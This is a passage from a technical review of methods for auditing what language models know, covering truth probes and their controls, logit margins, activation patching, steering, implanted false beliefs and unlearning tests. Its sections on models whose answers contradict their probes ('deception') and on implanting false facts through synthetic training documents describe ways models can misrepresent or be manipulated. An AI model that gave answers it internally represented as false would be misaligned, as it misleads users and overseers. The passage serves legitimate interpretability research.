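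On ConfabQA, Llama's advantage was only 2.4 points, the same as Qwen's, probably because Llama answered 80.7% of the earlier questions correctly but only 0.2% of those from after the cutoff. The obscure questions weren't hard enough for Llama, so the year still predicted nearly all of its results. A set of questions that separates "after the cutoff" from "unknown" for one model may not do so for another, so auditors have to check it for each model.

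Kazei suggests that Llama's stronger signal comes from a training stage that taught it to decline questions it tended to get wrong. This is plausible but untested, because no experiment changed the training while keeping the model the same. The weak result for Qwen applies only to the activations before the answer. Kazei cites other work that found information about truth concentrated in the activations for the answer itself.

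### New topics, phrasings and negations

A text-only classifier can rule out only the cues its designer thought of. A more demanding control tests the probe on statements that differ from its training data, such as statements about another subject or with another sentence structure. A probe trained on sentences like "Quillan designed the lighthouse" should also work on sentences like "The lighthouse is Quillan's work". The test sentences should be about different lighthouses, so that the probe can't rely on the labels it saw in training.

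Kazei trained probes on one set of questions and applied them unchanged to the others. Llama's probes kept about four fifths of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. Probes for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, beat that baseline by an average of 13.1 points when trained and tested on the same set, but fell 7.0 points below it on the other sets, apparently because they relied on patterns specific to each set.

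Negation is a particularly useful test because it reverses a statement's truth while keeping most of its words. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the activations of LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model, using statements about several subjects. Their probes were small neural networks, modelled on those in an earlier study that reported good results across subjects. The table gives the range of accuracies over three late layers. About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

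| Subject of the test | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on some negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0–82.6% | 37.3–40.8% | 52.6–60.1% |
| Companies | 72.2–76.6% | 43.1–55.5% | 56.7–62.9% |

Five of the six results in the third column are below chance. A probe that completely ignored the word "not" would get the negated statements right exactly when it got the originals wrong, so 82.6% accuracy would become 17.4%. The result of about 40% suggests that the probes partly ignored negation. They may have detected whether the things mentioned in a sentence belong together, as the earth and the sun do, whatever the sentence says about them.

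For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training data, along with negated statements on the other subject. The probes still did only slightly better than chance, which is good evidence that they had not detected a general representation of truth. The model may still have one that a different probe or more varied training data would reveal. LLaMA 30B is also several generations old now.

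Training a probe without labels doesn't solve the problem either. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses pairs of statements such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". It trains the probe to give the two statements probabilities p₁ and p₂ that add up to 1 and are far apart, by minimising:

(1 − p₁ − p₂)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

A probe that gives every affirmative statement 0.99 and every negated one 0.01 has a loss of just 0.0001, even though it detects only the word "not". If half of the affirmative statements are true, its accuracy is 50%. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by adjusting the activations of affirmative and negated statements to have the same average and spread. On Levinstein and Herrmann's statements, the probes still consistently ended up with this solution.

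### Facts the model never learned

A probe for truth learns from what people know, while the auditor wants to find out what the model knows. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, include this mismatch in a list of five assumptions that they consider flawed:

- Truth and falsehood are two ends of a single scale in the model's activations.
- The model has retained everything that people know.
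- The scores of a probe are reliable probabilities.
- Every statement is either true or false.
- The last token carries the information about truth.

The second assumption limits how accurate a probe can be, and auditors can check whether a probe exceeds that limit. Suppose the model knows 60% of the facts in a test and has no information about the rest. A probe that depends entirely on the model's knowledge can then score at most 60 + 0.5 × 40, or 80%. If it scores 90%, some of its accuracy must come from elsewhere, such as the labels or the wording. The limit is only accurate if the 60% estimate is, and that estimate is hard to obtain because a model may know facts that it fails to express.

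The fourth assumption affects how to interpret a score of 0.5. The model may lack the relevant knowledge, the probe may have had too little training, or the text may be neither true nor false, as with a request. To separate these cases, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained a probe with a third category, "neither". The probe can also select which tokens to use, and it abstains when a statement falls outside the range in which its predictions are reliable.

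Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's examples of "neither" include statements about places that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They generated the names from letter patterns in real ones. A standard probe that compares the average activations of true and false statements gave some of these statements high scores, although the model can't have learned anything about them. Auditors can run the same check on any truth probe. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call it selectivity, but it is different from Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name.

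The third category relies on invented names, so the probe may learn to detect unusual words instead of missing knowledge. A stricter test would use real but obscure places that are unlikely to appear in the model's training data, and check whether the probe also puts statements about them in the third category.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found that truth and falsehood didn't always behave as opposites. They also reported that some models may require nonlinear probes. The other controls matter more for these probes, because Hewitt and Liang showed that larger, nonlinear probes can memorise more from their labels.

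### Separating truth from plausibility

Even a probe that passes all these tests may be detecting whether a statement is plausible or commonly believed, since these properties nearly coincide with truth. One of the data sets that Levinstein and Herrmann used labels as true the statement that humans have five senses, which is commonly believed but not clearly correct. A probe for common belief would match this label even if a probe for truth did not.

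Suppose that in a set of 1,000 statements, half of them true, 85% of the true statements sound plausible and 85% of the false ones sound implausible. A probe that detects only plausibility would be 85% accurate, but it would get all 150 exceptions wrong: the 75 true statements that sound implausible and the 75 false ones that sound plausible. The auditor should report accuracy on these exceptions separately. To identify them, the auditor can get plausibility ratings from people who don't know the answers or from a model that wasn't trained on the facts.

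Another check is to test the probe on statements about events after the training cutoff, which the model can't know about. If the probe still separates true statements from false ones, it must be using plausibility, older knowledge or cues in the text, as the classifier in Ye and colleagues' study apparently did.

The cleanest way to rule out plausibility is to assign facts at random. The auditor invents 200 lighthouses with two possible architects each, picks one architect per lighthouse by coin toss, and trains a model on those facts. A second model is trained with the other architect for every lighthouse. The probe is tested on the same statements in both models, so neither wording nor plausibility can explain why it classifies "Edda Quillan designed the Marrowick lighthouse" as true in one and false in the other. The probe must be trained on different lighthouses from those it is tested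 on, since it could otherwise learn the answers from its labels. This method works only for models that the auditor can train.

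## Checking the probe against the model's answers and behaviour

Suppose a probe passes all of these controls and classifies "Edda Quillan designed the Marrowick lighthouse" as true, but the model names another architect when asked. The model may have learned the fact without being able to express it. It may also answer yes to almost every question in a certain format, or the probe may detect information that the model doesn't use to answer. The auditor can check these possibilities by comparing the probe's output with the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, and by changing the model's activations to see whether its answers change.

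### Hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge, which a model's activations reveal better than its output does, in three open models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B). They used about 1,700 questions on four kinds of hard-to-guess fact: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. Each model generated 1,000 answers to each question. The researchers added the correct answer when it was missing, as it was for 64% of questions, and another language model marked every answer as right or wrong.

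Each answer received four scores. Three used only the model's output: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct. The fourth came from a linear probe trained on other questions that the model had answered correctly.

The table shows how the scores ranked Gemma's answers to a question about who makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW also has an engine called B58. There were two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

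| Score | Highest-ranked answer | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
| Probability adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" | Volvo Buses and BMW Group, tied | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

A random ranking would put both correct answers on top once in 15 attempts, so a single question is weak evidence. But the probe did better than the best output score for every model and every type of question. Its K, the share of pairs ranked in the right order, was on average 40% higher in relative terms, as 0.7 is compared with 0.5. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

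For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. In about one in six of these cases (9% of all questions), the probe ranked the added correct answer above every wrong one. A random ranking would do this as often only if each question had about five wrong answers, and 1,000 attempts at a hard question probably produce many more. However, the probe might be responding to the source of the answers, because the wrong ones came from the model and the added ones from a database. An auditor can test this by also adding database answers that are correct for other questions but wrong for the one being asked. If the probe ranks these first nearly as often, the result isn't evidence of knowledge.

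Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest among the 1,000 generated raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answers that were missing, which is only possible if the answers are already known.

### The logit margin

Before choosing a token, a model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. For a yes-or-no question, the logit margin is the logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO". If the model must choose between the two, it answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. A margin of 3 makes YES about 20 times as probable as NO (e³ ≈ 20).

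In this invented example, a model answers four questions about who designed a lighthouse.

| Correct answer | Margin | Model's answer | Answer with a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 3.8 | YES | YES |
| YES | 3.3 | YES | YES |
| NO | 2.7 | YES | NO |
| NO | 2.4 | YES | NO |

The model's answers are only 50% correct, but its margins separate the two groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1. The information is therefore in the output, and the threshold is in the wrong place. An auditor who compared a probe only with the answers might instead conclude that the model was hiding what it knew. The margin equals the difference between the two tokens' log probabilities, so an auditor can calculate it for any closed model whose provider returns them.

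In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, the premises of 600 logical arguments and asked whether a conclusion followed. Each argument appeared once with its valid conclusion and once with an invalid one that differed in a single detail, such as an added "not". The model answered YES all 1,200 times.

A probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, even for types of argument it hadn't trained on. But the logit margin had an AUC of 0.887 without any training. All the margins were positive, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues chose a new threshold using 29 of the 30 types of argument and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each type, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

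| | 0.6B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when choosing between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage, before rounding the AUCs | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy with the fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the new threshold. They moved the average margin close to zero and raised the smallest model's accuracy to 81.4%. Its accuracy rose to 90.2% when it could reason at length before answering, so the threshold didn't cause all of its errors.

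When the 8B model could answer freely, its accuracy was only 84.8%, mainly because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. An auditor should check for such responses before treating a low score as evidence that the model lacks knowledge.

### Three diagnoses

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations for answers that are no better than chance.

| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | Consequence |
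|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new threshold or better prompt can correct the answers |
| Concealed | About 0.5 | High | Only someone with access to the activations can recover the information |
| Undetected | Low | Low | There is no evidence of the information at any layer |

The smallest model was mostly miscalibrated, but the probe's advantage of 0.076 suggests that the model's activations also contained some information that the margin didn't reflect.

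To check that the method doesn't find hidden information everywhere, the researchers described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it ended up at a given position. The wrong positions were correct for other paths, so the position alone gave no clue. For paths of four to six moves, the smallest model's margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so neither detected much information about the answer. For two or three moves, the figures were 0.59 and 0.70. The model had apparently worked out part of the answer, and the probe detected more of it than the margin did.

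In a fourth pattern, the margin separates the two groups with the labels reversed. When the researchers asked for "B" if the conclusion was valid and "A" if not, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options. This is almost perfect separation in the wrong direction, which no change of threshold can correct. An AUC far below 0.5 is therefore also evidence that the margin carries information about validity.

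### From logic to factual recall

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output. Their experiments support this for logical arguments, but not yet for facts. The premises were in the prompt, so the model had to work out an answer rather than retrieve one from its parameters. The probe also relied partly on how plausible the conclusions were, since a version given only the conclusions still had an AUC of 0.817. The material was synthetic, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters.

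A misplaced threshold does not explain the gap in Gekhman and colleagues' study either, because K compares the scores of different answers to the same question, and adding a constant to all of them leaves K unchanged. The study also scored answers by the probability of "True", which is close to the logit margin, and the probe still did better. The small gap for Llama fits well with Villuri and colleagues' results, but the large one for Gemma does not. Using the logits themselves would be an improvement. In the Volvo example, "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" both had a probability of 0.980, and a tie counts as a failure in K, but their logits might have differed.

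Villuri and colleagues also warn about probes that predict whether a model's own written answer is correct. When their models wrote conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness as well as the probe or better. For the 4B model, the features had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818 under the stricter marking scheme. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to see without the activations. Marking answers by keywords made this problem worse, because the labels then depended partly on wording.

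Short factual answers such as names offer fewer clues of this kind, but an auditor still needs to compare the probe with a text-only classifier and with the logit margin. These comparisons would help the auditor interpret results like the gap Ye and colleagues found between probe and answers for rare entities.

### Disagreements without deception

When a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, one possible interpretation is that the model is lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested this interpretation on two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using three sets of questions. They checked how much probability the probe and the model assigned to their answers.

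Suppose a model gives a rival architect a probability of 0.9, and the probe gives Quillan, the correct answer, 0.55. The probe is only narrowly right, so this doesn't show that the activations clearly identified Quillan. Liu and colleagues call this type of disagreement confabulation. They reserve "deception" for cases where the probe gives a high probability to the right answer and the model gives one to a wrong answer, and even then they don't claim that the model intends to deceive. In a third type, heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the model on others.

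Most disagreements between the probe and the model's answers arose when one of them was uncertain. "Deception" was common only on CREAK, a set of true and false statements, where the probe also made many errors. GPT-J's answers on CREAK were 50.4% correct, compared with 71.0% for the probe. The researchers didn't test for a misplaced threshold, which could produce a result like this, but they suspected that better prompts would substantially change the CREAK results. On four of the six combinations of model and question set, averaging the probe's probabilities with the model's gave better accuracy than the probe alone.

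Their study also shows that the usual comparison is unfair, because only the probe benefits from labelled examples. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two question sets and trailed it by 1.7 on the third. Both models are very old, so the frequencies are weak evidence about current ones. An auditor can make the comparison fairer by using the same examples to fit a threshold or write a better prompt.

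A probe can also be accurate about something that doesn't determine the answer. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong number. Probes detected the error with an AUC of at least 0.98 in all five model versions. The same probes did about as well as chance at predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong, with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.53.

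When Goel and colleagues had the models redo the wrong step, the probe flagged 32–39% of the cases instead of 96–100%, but the models solved no more problems. So the error the probe detected was probably not the main reason for the wrong answers. The failure predictions may rest on few cases, because the standard models solved only 23–31% of the problems even without an inserted error. The results also concern an error in the prompt, not a fact from training. But they show why an auditor must test directly whether a model uses some information before claiming that it does.

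### Erasing the information

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use by erasing information from the activations, as Harding also proposes. A linear version of the test has four steps:

1. Train a probe at one layer, for example to distinguish true statements from false ones. Its weights, scaled to length 1, define a direction w.
2. Remove this direction from the activations h by computing h′ = h − (w·h)w.
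3. Train a new probe on the result and remove its direction too. Repeat until no linear probe beats guessing on held-back statements.
4. Let the model continue from the altered activations and compare its answers with the originals.

With just two activations, h = (2, 1), and probe weights w = (0.6, 0.8), the weighted sum w·h is 2. Subtracting 2w from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose weighted sum is zero. Subtracting the matching multiple of w for every statement gives them all the same score, so this probe can't tell them apart.

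If the answers get worse, the model was using something the auditor removed. This may not have been truth, because the same directions can also carry plausibility or information about names. Removing many directions also does general damage. For example, if erasing 20 directions lowers accuracy on lighthouse questions from 80% to 60%, and erasing 20 random directions lowers it to 65%, only the 5-point difference is evidence that the model used the erased information. The auditor should also check unrelated tasks, such as grammar, to see whether the damage is specific.

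If the answers stay the same, the model may still use the information. It may store the information in a form that linear probes miss, or later layers may recover it from tokens the auditor didn't alter.

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT and found that a probe's accuracy for a property didn't indicate how much the model's predictions depended on that property. A probe with 95% accuracy is therefore no better evidence that the model uses a property than a probe with 75% accuracy.

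### Swapping activations between prompts

Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations on one prompt with those from another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with two landmarks. The auditor runs "The Eiffel Tower is in" through the model and saves the activations of one component. They then run "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activations inserted at the same place. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component is probably important for recalling the location. The advantage over erasure is that the model really produces the inserted activations.

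Swapping a whole component changes everything it carries, so researchers often swap only one direction, such as a probe's:

h′ = h + (w·g − w·h)w

Here h and g are the activations from the second and first prompts. This is more precise, but it can produce a misleading result that Makelov and colleagues call an illusion. They demonstrate it with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. Its three activations are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second plus the third. The first activation isn't connected to the output and the second is always zero, so only the third carries x to the output.

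Suppose the input is 1, and the auditor swaps in activations from an input of 5 along a direction that weights the first two activations equally. The activations (1, 0, 1) become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap changes the output through a route that the network never uses, even though it seems to have found where the network stores its input. Along that direction, the difference between the two inputs comes from the first activation, which can't affect the output, but the swap also changes the second, which can.

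Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The model had to complete sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives something to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". The table shows how far swapping reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers swapped | Reduction |
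|---|---|
| One direction within the layer-8 component | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% |
| The whole component | −8% |
| One direction in the model's main stream of activations | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 127.5% |

Swapping the whole component did not weaken the right answer, even though the first direction looks important. Removing the disconnected part also eliminated most of that direction's effect, whereas the direction in the main stream, which passes information from layer to layer, kept nearly all of its effect. An auditor can run both checks before claiming that a direction carries a fact.

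A probe's direction can also include a part that doesn't affect the model's output, because a probe only needs activations that vary with the label. Makelov and colleagues also found that patching a direction during factual recall can change the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, and that some methods of editing facts can work in the same way. Changing a layer so that the model gives a new answer therefore doesn't prove that the layer stored the old one.

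A swap can also fail even though the component matters, because the fact may be present elsewhere or normally inactive backup components may take over. The same can happen after erasure.

### Steering along the probe's direction

In steering, the auditor adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations, h′ = h + αw, and checks whether the output changes as expected. Kazei did this with Qwen3-1.7B and ConfabQA, using a probe that distinguished refusals from wrong answers. He pushed the activations once, just before the model began its answer, and tested 30 questions of each type. Push sizes are relative to the average length of the activation vectors, and positive pushes are towards refusal.

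| Outcome without a push | Outcome counted | Push of −1.2 | No push | Push of 0.9 | Push of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Opens like a refusal | 0% | 10% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong answer | Refuses | 10% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Refusal | Refuses | 17% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal | Answers wrongly | 77% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct answer | Answers correctly | 93% | 100% | 57% | 53% |

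Pushing the model away from refusal mostly produced wrong answers, whereas it should have produced correct ones if the model had been refusing to state facts it knew. The model still gave about half of its correct answers under the strongest push towards refusal, often after an opening such as "As of". With only 30 questions, the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 70%.

The direction therefore controls whether the model starts to refuse, not whether it knows the fact. Kazei got almost the same share of refusals from wrong answers by forcing the model to begin with the opening words of a refusal, without changing its activations. So a probe's ability to predict refusals is not evidence that the model is withholding an answer.

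He also steered along the direction of the probe that predicted correct answers, but this had no comparable effect. The few answers that changed came mostly from the same borderline questions, whichever way he steered. We would expect this if a correct answer needs a particular fact, which a general direction for correctness can't supply. The model may still use the direction, though, because steering once at one point in the text may be too little to change its answers.

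Steering can also give a false positive. A large push can create activations that the model never produces by itself, so a change in the output may show only that the direction can affect it. Pushes of the same size in random directions are a useful control, and in Qwen they had little effect when they were no larger than the activations. The auditor should also try both signs and several sizes, since a real effect should reverse with the sign and grow with the size.

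A successful push doesn't show that a direction is the only one that works. Kazei found three directions, 50° to 81° apart, that all made the model open with a refusal. In another comparison, two probes predicted refusals equally well, but pushing along one probe's direction had only half the effect of pushing along the other's.

### Facts implanted by training

Researchers can also study how a model uses a belief by implanting a new one and checking how widely it affects the model's answers and behaviour. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They compared three methods: a persuasive prompt, a direct edit of the parameters, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

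The researchers also tested the models on tasks that didn't ask about the claims directly. For the cake claim, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models given the prompt or trained on the documents usually behaved as if the claim were true. The direct edits often changed one answer without affecting related ones.

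When challenged, prompted models often gave up the false claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept it. The researchers told the models that their training had included something false, asked them to criticise texts containing the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Longer reasoning made little difference in Qwen3-32B. A follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), used document training to teach models to accept whatever facts the prompt listed. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the beliefs were still less resistant to repeated objections than those from training on a single fact.

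Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were harder to implant. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An auditor who ran only one of these tests would have wrongly predicted the result of the other.

Slocum and colleagues also applied truth probes that they had trained on general knowledge. After both prompting and document training, the probes usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. An auditor can check whether the wording caused this by running the same statements through the original model. Even if it didn't, the probe's result is evidence of how the model treats the claim at that moment, not of how firmly it holds it, because the prompted models soon abandoned claims that the probes had classified as true.

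In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 facts that the model already knew. For each of the 60 facts, they trained a probe on the other 59 to separate false from true, then tested it on the one left out. The probe classified most of the implanted false facts as false, but not the most plausible ones, such as invented events after the model's training cutoff. This suggests that those facts look like real knowledge in the activations, although another probe or layer might reveal a difference.

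When the probe did identify an implanted fact, it may have detected that the model still represented the fact as false. But the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe relied partly on traces of this wording. They therefore caution that a model may believe an implanted fact even if a probe can tell it apart from a real one.

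## Concluding that a model does not know a fact

Most of the controls so far guard against finding knowledge where there is none, but it is also a mistake to treat a failed test as proof of ignorance. A failure is strong evidence that a model doesn't know a fact only if the model would almost certainly have passed had it known it. Suppose an auditor tests 100 facts that a model knows and 100 that it doesn't, using a test with a power of 40% and a false positive rate of 1%. The model fails on 60 of the known facts and 99 of the unknown ones, so 38% of the failures concern facts that it knows. With a power of 95%, that share would be only 5%.

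### Wrong answers and refusals

A model may answer a question wrongly because it can't retrieve the fact when asked in that way. In an extreme example from *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a model that had seen 300 facts only as plain statements could not produce any of them when the request took the form of a list. The researchers then repeated the training with a share of other facts written as requests in five formats, while the 300 tested facts still appeared only as statements.

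| Share of facts written as requests | Correct answers to list requests |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% |
| 1% | 12.2% |
| 5% | 38.1% |
| 20% | 74.4% |

Writing 5% of the facts as extra paraphrased statements instead gave only 0.3%, so the improvement came from the requests. They may also have changed how the model stored the facts, as mixed-in questions apparently did in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. In either case, the zero in the first row doesn't mean that the model learned nothing from the statements. An auditor can check for this by asking about well-known facts in the same format and seeing whether the model fails on those too, which would mean the format is the problem.

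Refusals need to be counted separately from wrong answers. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 40, it may know the answers to anywhere between 40 and 80 of them. This range ignores lucky guesses and the possibility that the model knows some of the answers it got wrong. Kazei's steering experiment showed that a refusal doesn't imply hidden knowledge either. An auditor with access to the model's probabilities can avoid refusals by comparing the probabilities of several possible answers.

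### Texts and canaries that a model does not reproduce

A failed extraction doesn't show that a text was absent from the training data, as the example of *Killer Instinct* illustrates. It also doesn't show that the model hasn't memorised the text, because a different prompt might work. Cooper and colleagues point out that the conformal test limits only false positives, so it can miss memorised text.

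Developers can also deliberately suppress recitation. Apertus is a family of open models from Swiss universities, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its developers used a variant of the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens of each passage out of the loss. The model isn't trained to predict those tokens, so it tends to get them wrong when reciting the passage. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) reports that this effectively prevented verbatim recall even of texts that occurred 128 times in training, but also discusses cases where the method failed.

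An extraction test on Apertus could therefore find no memorised text from a passage that the model saw 128 times. This doesn't tell the auditor whether the model learned the facts in the passage, because the model still trained on most of the tokens, and other texts may state the same facts in different words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues observed that models very often learn the facts in a document without memorising its wording.

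If a model doesn't recite a canary, the auditor has several explanations to consider:

- **Too few repetitions.** Smart Compose, for example, retained almost nothing of very rare canaries.
- **Deduplication.** A publisher may plant 64 copies, but a developer who removes duplicate documents may train on only one.
- **Output filters.** The provider may block certain strings after the model has generated them. The auditor can put the canary in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. If the response stops or changes at that point, a filter or a trained refusal may be responsible.
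- **Input filters.** A developer may have removed every file that contains a marker canary but kept copies of the benchmark questions from which someone had stripped it.

For planted canaries, the auditor should also check the exposure score, which can be high even without recitation.

### Stating a detection limit

To judge how much a negative result shows, the auditor can run the same test on texts that were certainly in the training data and count how many it detects. The auditor needs to know how many copies of each text the training data contained, either from searching an open corpus or because the developer planted the texts. In this invented example, the auditor tests 100 passages for each number of copies.

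| Copies in the training data | Passages detected |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 35 |
| 64 | 96 |

Suppose the test then finds no sign that the model memorised the Marrowick pamphlet. The auditor can report that the test detects 96% of comparable passages with 64 copies, 35% of those with 8, and 4% of those with one. If the auditor requires a power of 95%, the detection limit is between 8 and 64 copies. The result is good evidence against heavy repetition but almost no evidence against a single copy.

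The comparison passages should resemble the pamphlet in length and style and, if possible, appear at similar points in training, since timing can change how much a model memorises. The search should also count near-copies. If a passage that seems to occur once occurs 50 times with small edits, the test will look more powerful than it is. For closed models, an outsider can be nearly certain only that famous texts, such as the opening of the American Declaration of Independence, were in the training data. These texts occur so often online that detecting them shows little about the test's power to detect an obscure pamphlet.

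The true success rate may be above zero even when every attempt fails. If the rate is p, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%, so at 95% confidence the auditor can rule out only rates above about 1%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/n when all n attempts fail.

The meaning of this 1% depends on what the auditor asked. If the auditor asked about 300 facts drawn at random from a set of 10,000, the model may still answer questions about 100 of them. If the auditor asked one question 300 times, the model may still give the answer once in 100 attempts, and someone who tries 100 times would then have a 63% chance of getting it.

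The attempts must also be independent. If the 300 questions are five paraphrases for each of 60 facts, and the model tends to fail on all five together, the cautious limit is 3/60, or 5%. The limit also depends on the test's power. If the test detects only 40% of the facts that a model knows, a limit of 1% on detections becomes a limit of 2.5% on known facts (0.01 / 0.4).

### When a probe performs at chance

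A probe may find nothing because the auditor chose the wrong layer or token, because the model represents the information in a way that a linear probe can't read, or because the auditor used too few statements. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, show how to calculate whether the last explanation is plausible. They recommend reporting a null result as "underpowered" if the probe could not have detected an effect of the relevant size.

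If the scores carry no information, the AUC on n₁ true and n₂ false held-back statements scatters around 0.5 with a standard deviation of:

σ = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₂))

With 100 statements of each kind, σ is 0.041. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires an AUC of at least 0.5 + 1.645σ, or about 0.57. For an 80% chance of passing, the probe's true AUC must be about 0.5 + 2.49σ, or 0.60. A probe with a true AUC of 0.55 would usually fail, and the auditor would need about 820 held-back statements to detect it 80% of the time. Pooling the scores from cross-validation adds variation, so Hai and Li multiply σ by 1.4, which roughly doubles the number of statements needed.

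Their second result is about mixtures in which only some texts carry the signal. Suppose a model knows 10% of the facts in a test, and its activations perfectly separate true from false statements about those facts but carry no information about the rest. The probe scores statements about unknown facts between the known true and known false ones. It therefore ranks a true statement above a false one whenever at least one of them concerns a known fact, and half the time otherwise. Both concern unknown facts in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of pairs, so the AUC is 0.19 + 0.81/2, or about 0.60. With 200 statements, even a perfect probe would fail to detect this knowledge about one time in five.

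Hai and Li tested their theory on demographic attributes such as gender and religion, so applying it to facts is an extrapolation. In six models, the probes reached an AUC of 1.00 when every sentence mentioned the attribute. When only 30% did, they reached 0.67 to 0.73, below the formula's maximum of about 0.755. They fell short because they had to learn from only 300 sentences, most of them uninformative. In simulations, the share of informative sentences had to be 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical threshold before the probe detected the signal half the time.

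Switching to a nonlinear probe didn't generally help with so little data. One type had a median AUC 0.068 lower than the linear probe's, and the other's was 0.015 lower. Choosing a different layer did help in the two models that Hai and Li scanned completely. The last layer was never the best, and using the best one instead raised the AUC by 0.009 to 0.060. The best layer was often an early one, probably because the attributes were visible in the words, so this result may not apply to facts that a model has to recall.

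The auditor can directly measure a probe's power to detect known facts by mixing statements about facts the model reliably gives when asked with statements about invented facts, then finding the smallest share of known facts in the mixture that the probe can detect.

### Retraining a model after unlearning

Concluding that a model does not know a fact matters most when a developer claims to have removed hazardous or private information. Unlearning methods change a trained model's parameters so that it no longer gives the information. One method, RMU, pushes the activations for hazardous texts in a random direction. Probes then perform poorly, but users can still extract the information with carefully written prompts.

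Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal more strictly. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has truly lost this fact, its parameters should not differ in any predictable way from those it would have had if the year had been 1949. Nobody can check this directly in a large model, so Deeb and Roger introduced a test that retrains the model on some of the removed facts and asks about others:

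1. Choose facts that nobody could infer from one another, and divide them at random into five groups.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all five groups.
3. Fine-tune the model on four of the groups.
4. Ask about the fifth group.

If a model is retrained on four groups of facts and then correctly answers questions about the remaining group, it must have kept the facts in that group, because the retraining didn't supply them. The retraining only undid a general tendency not to give such answers.

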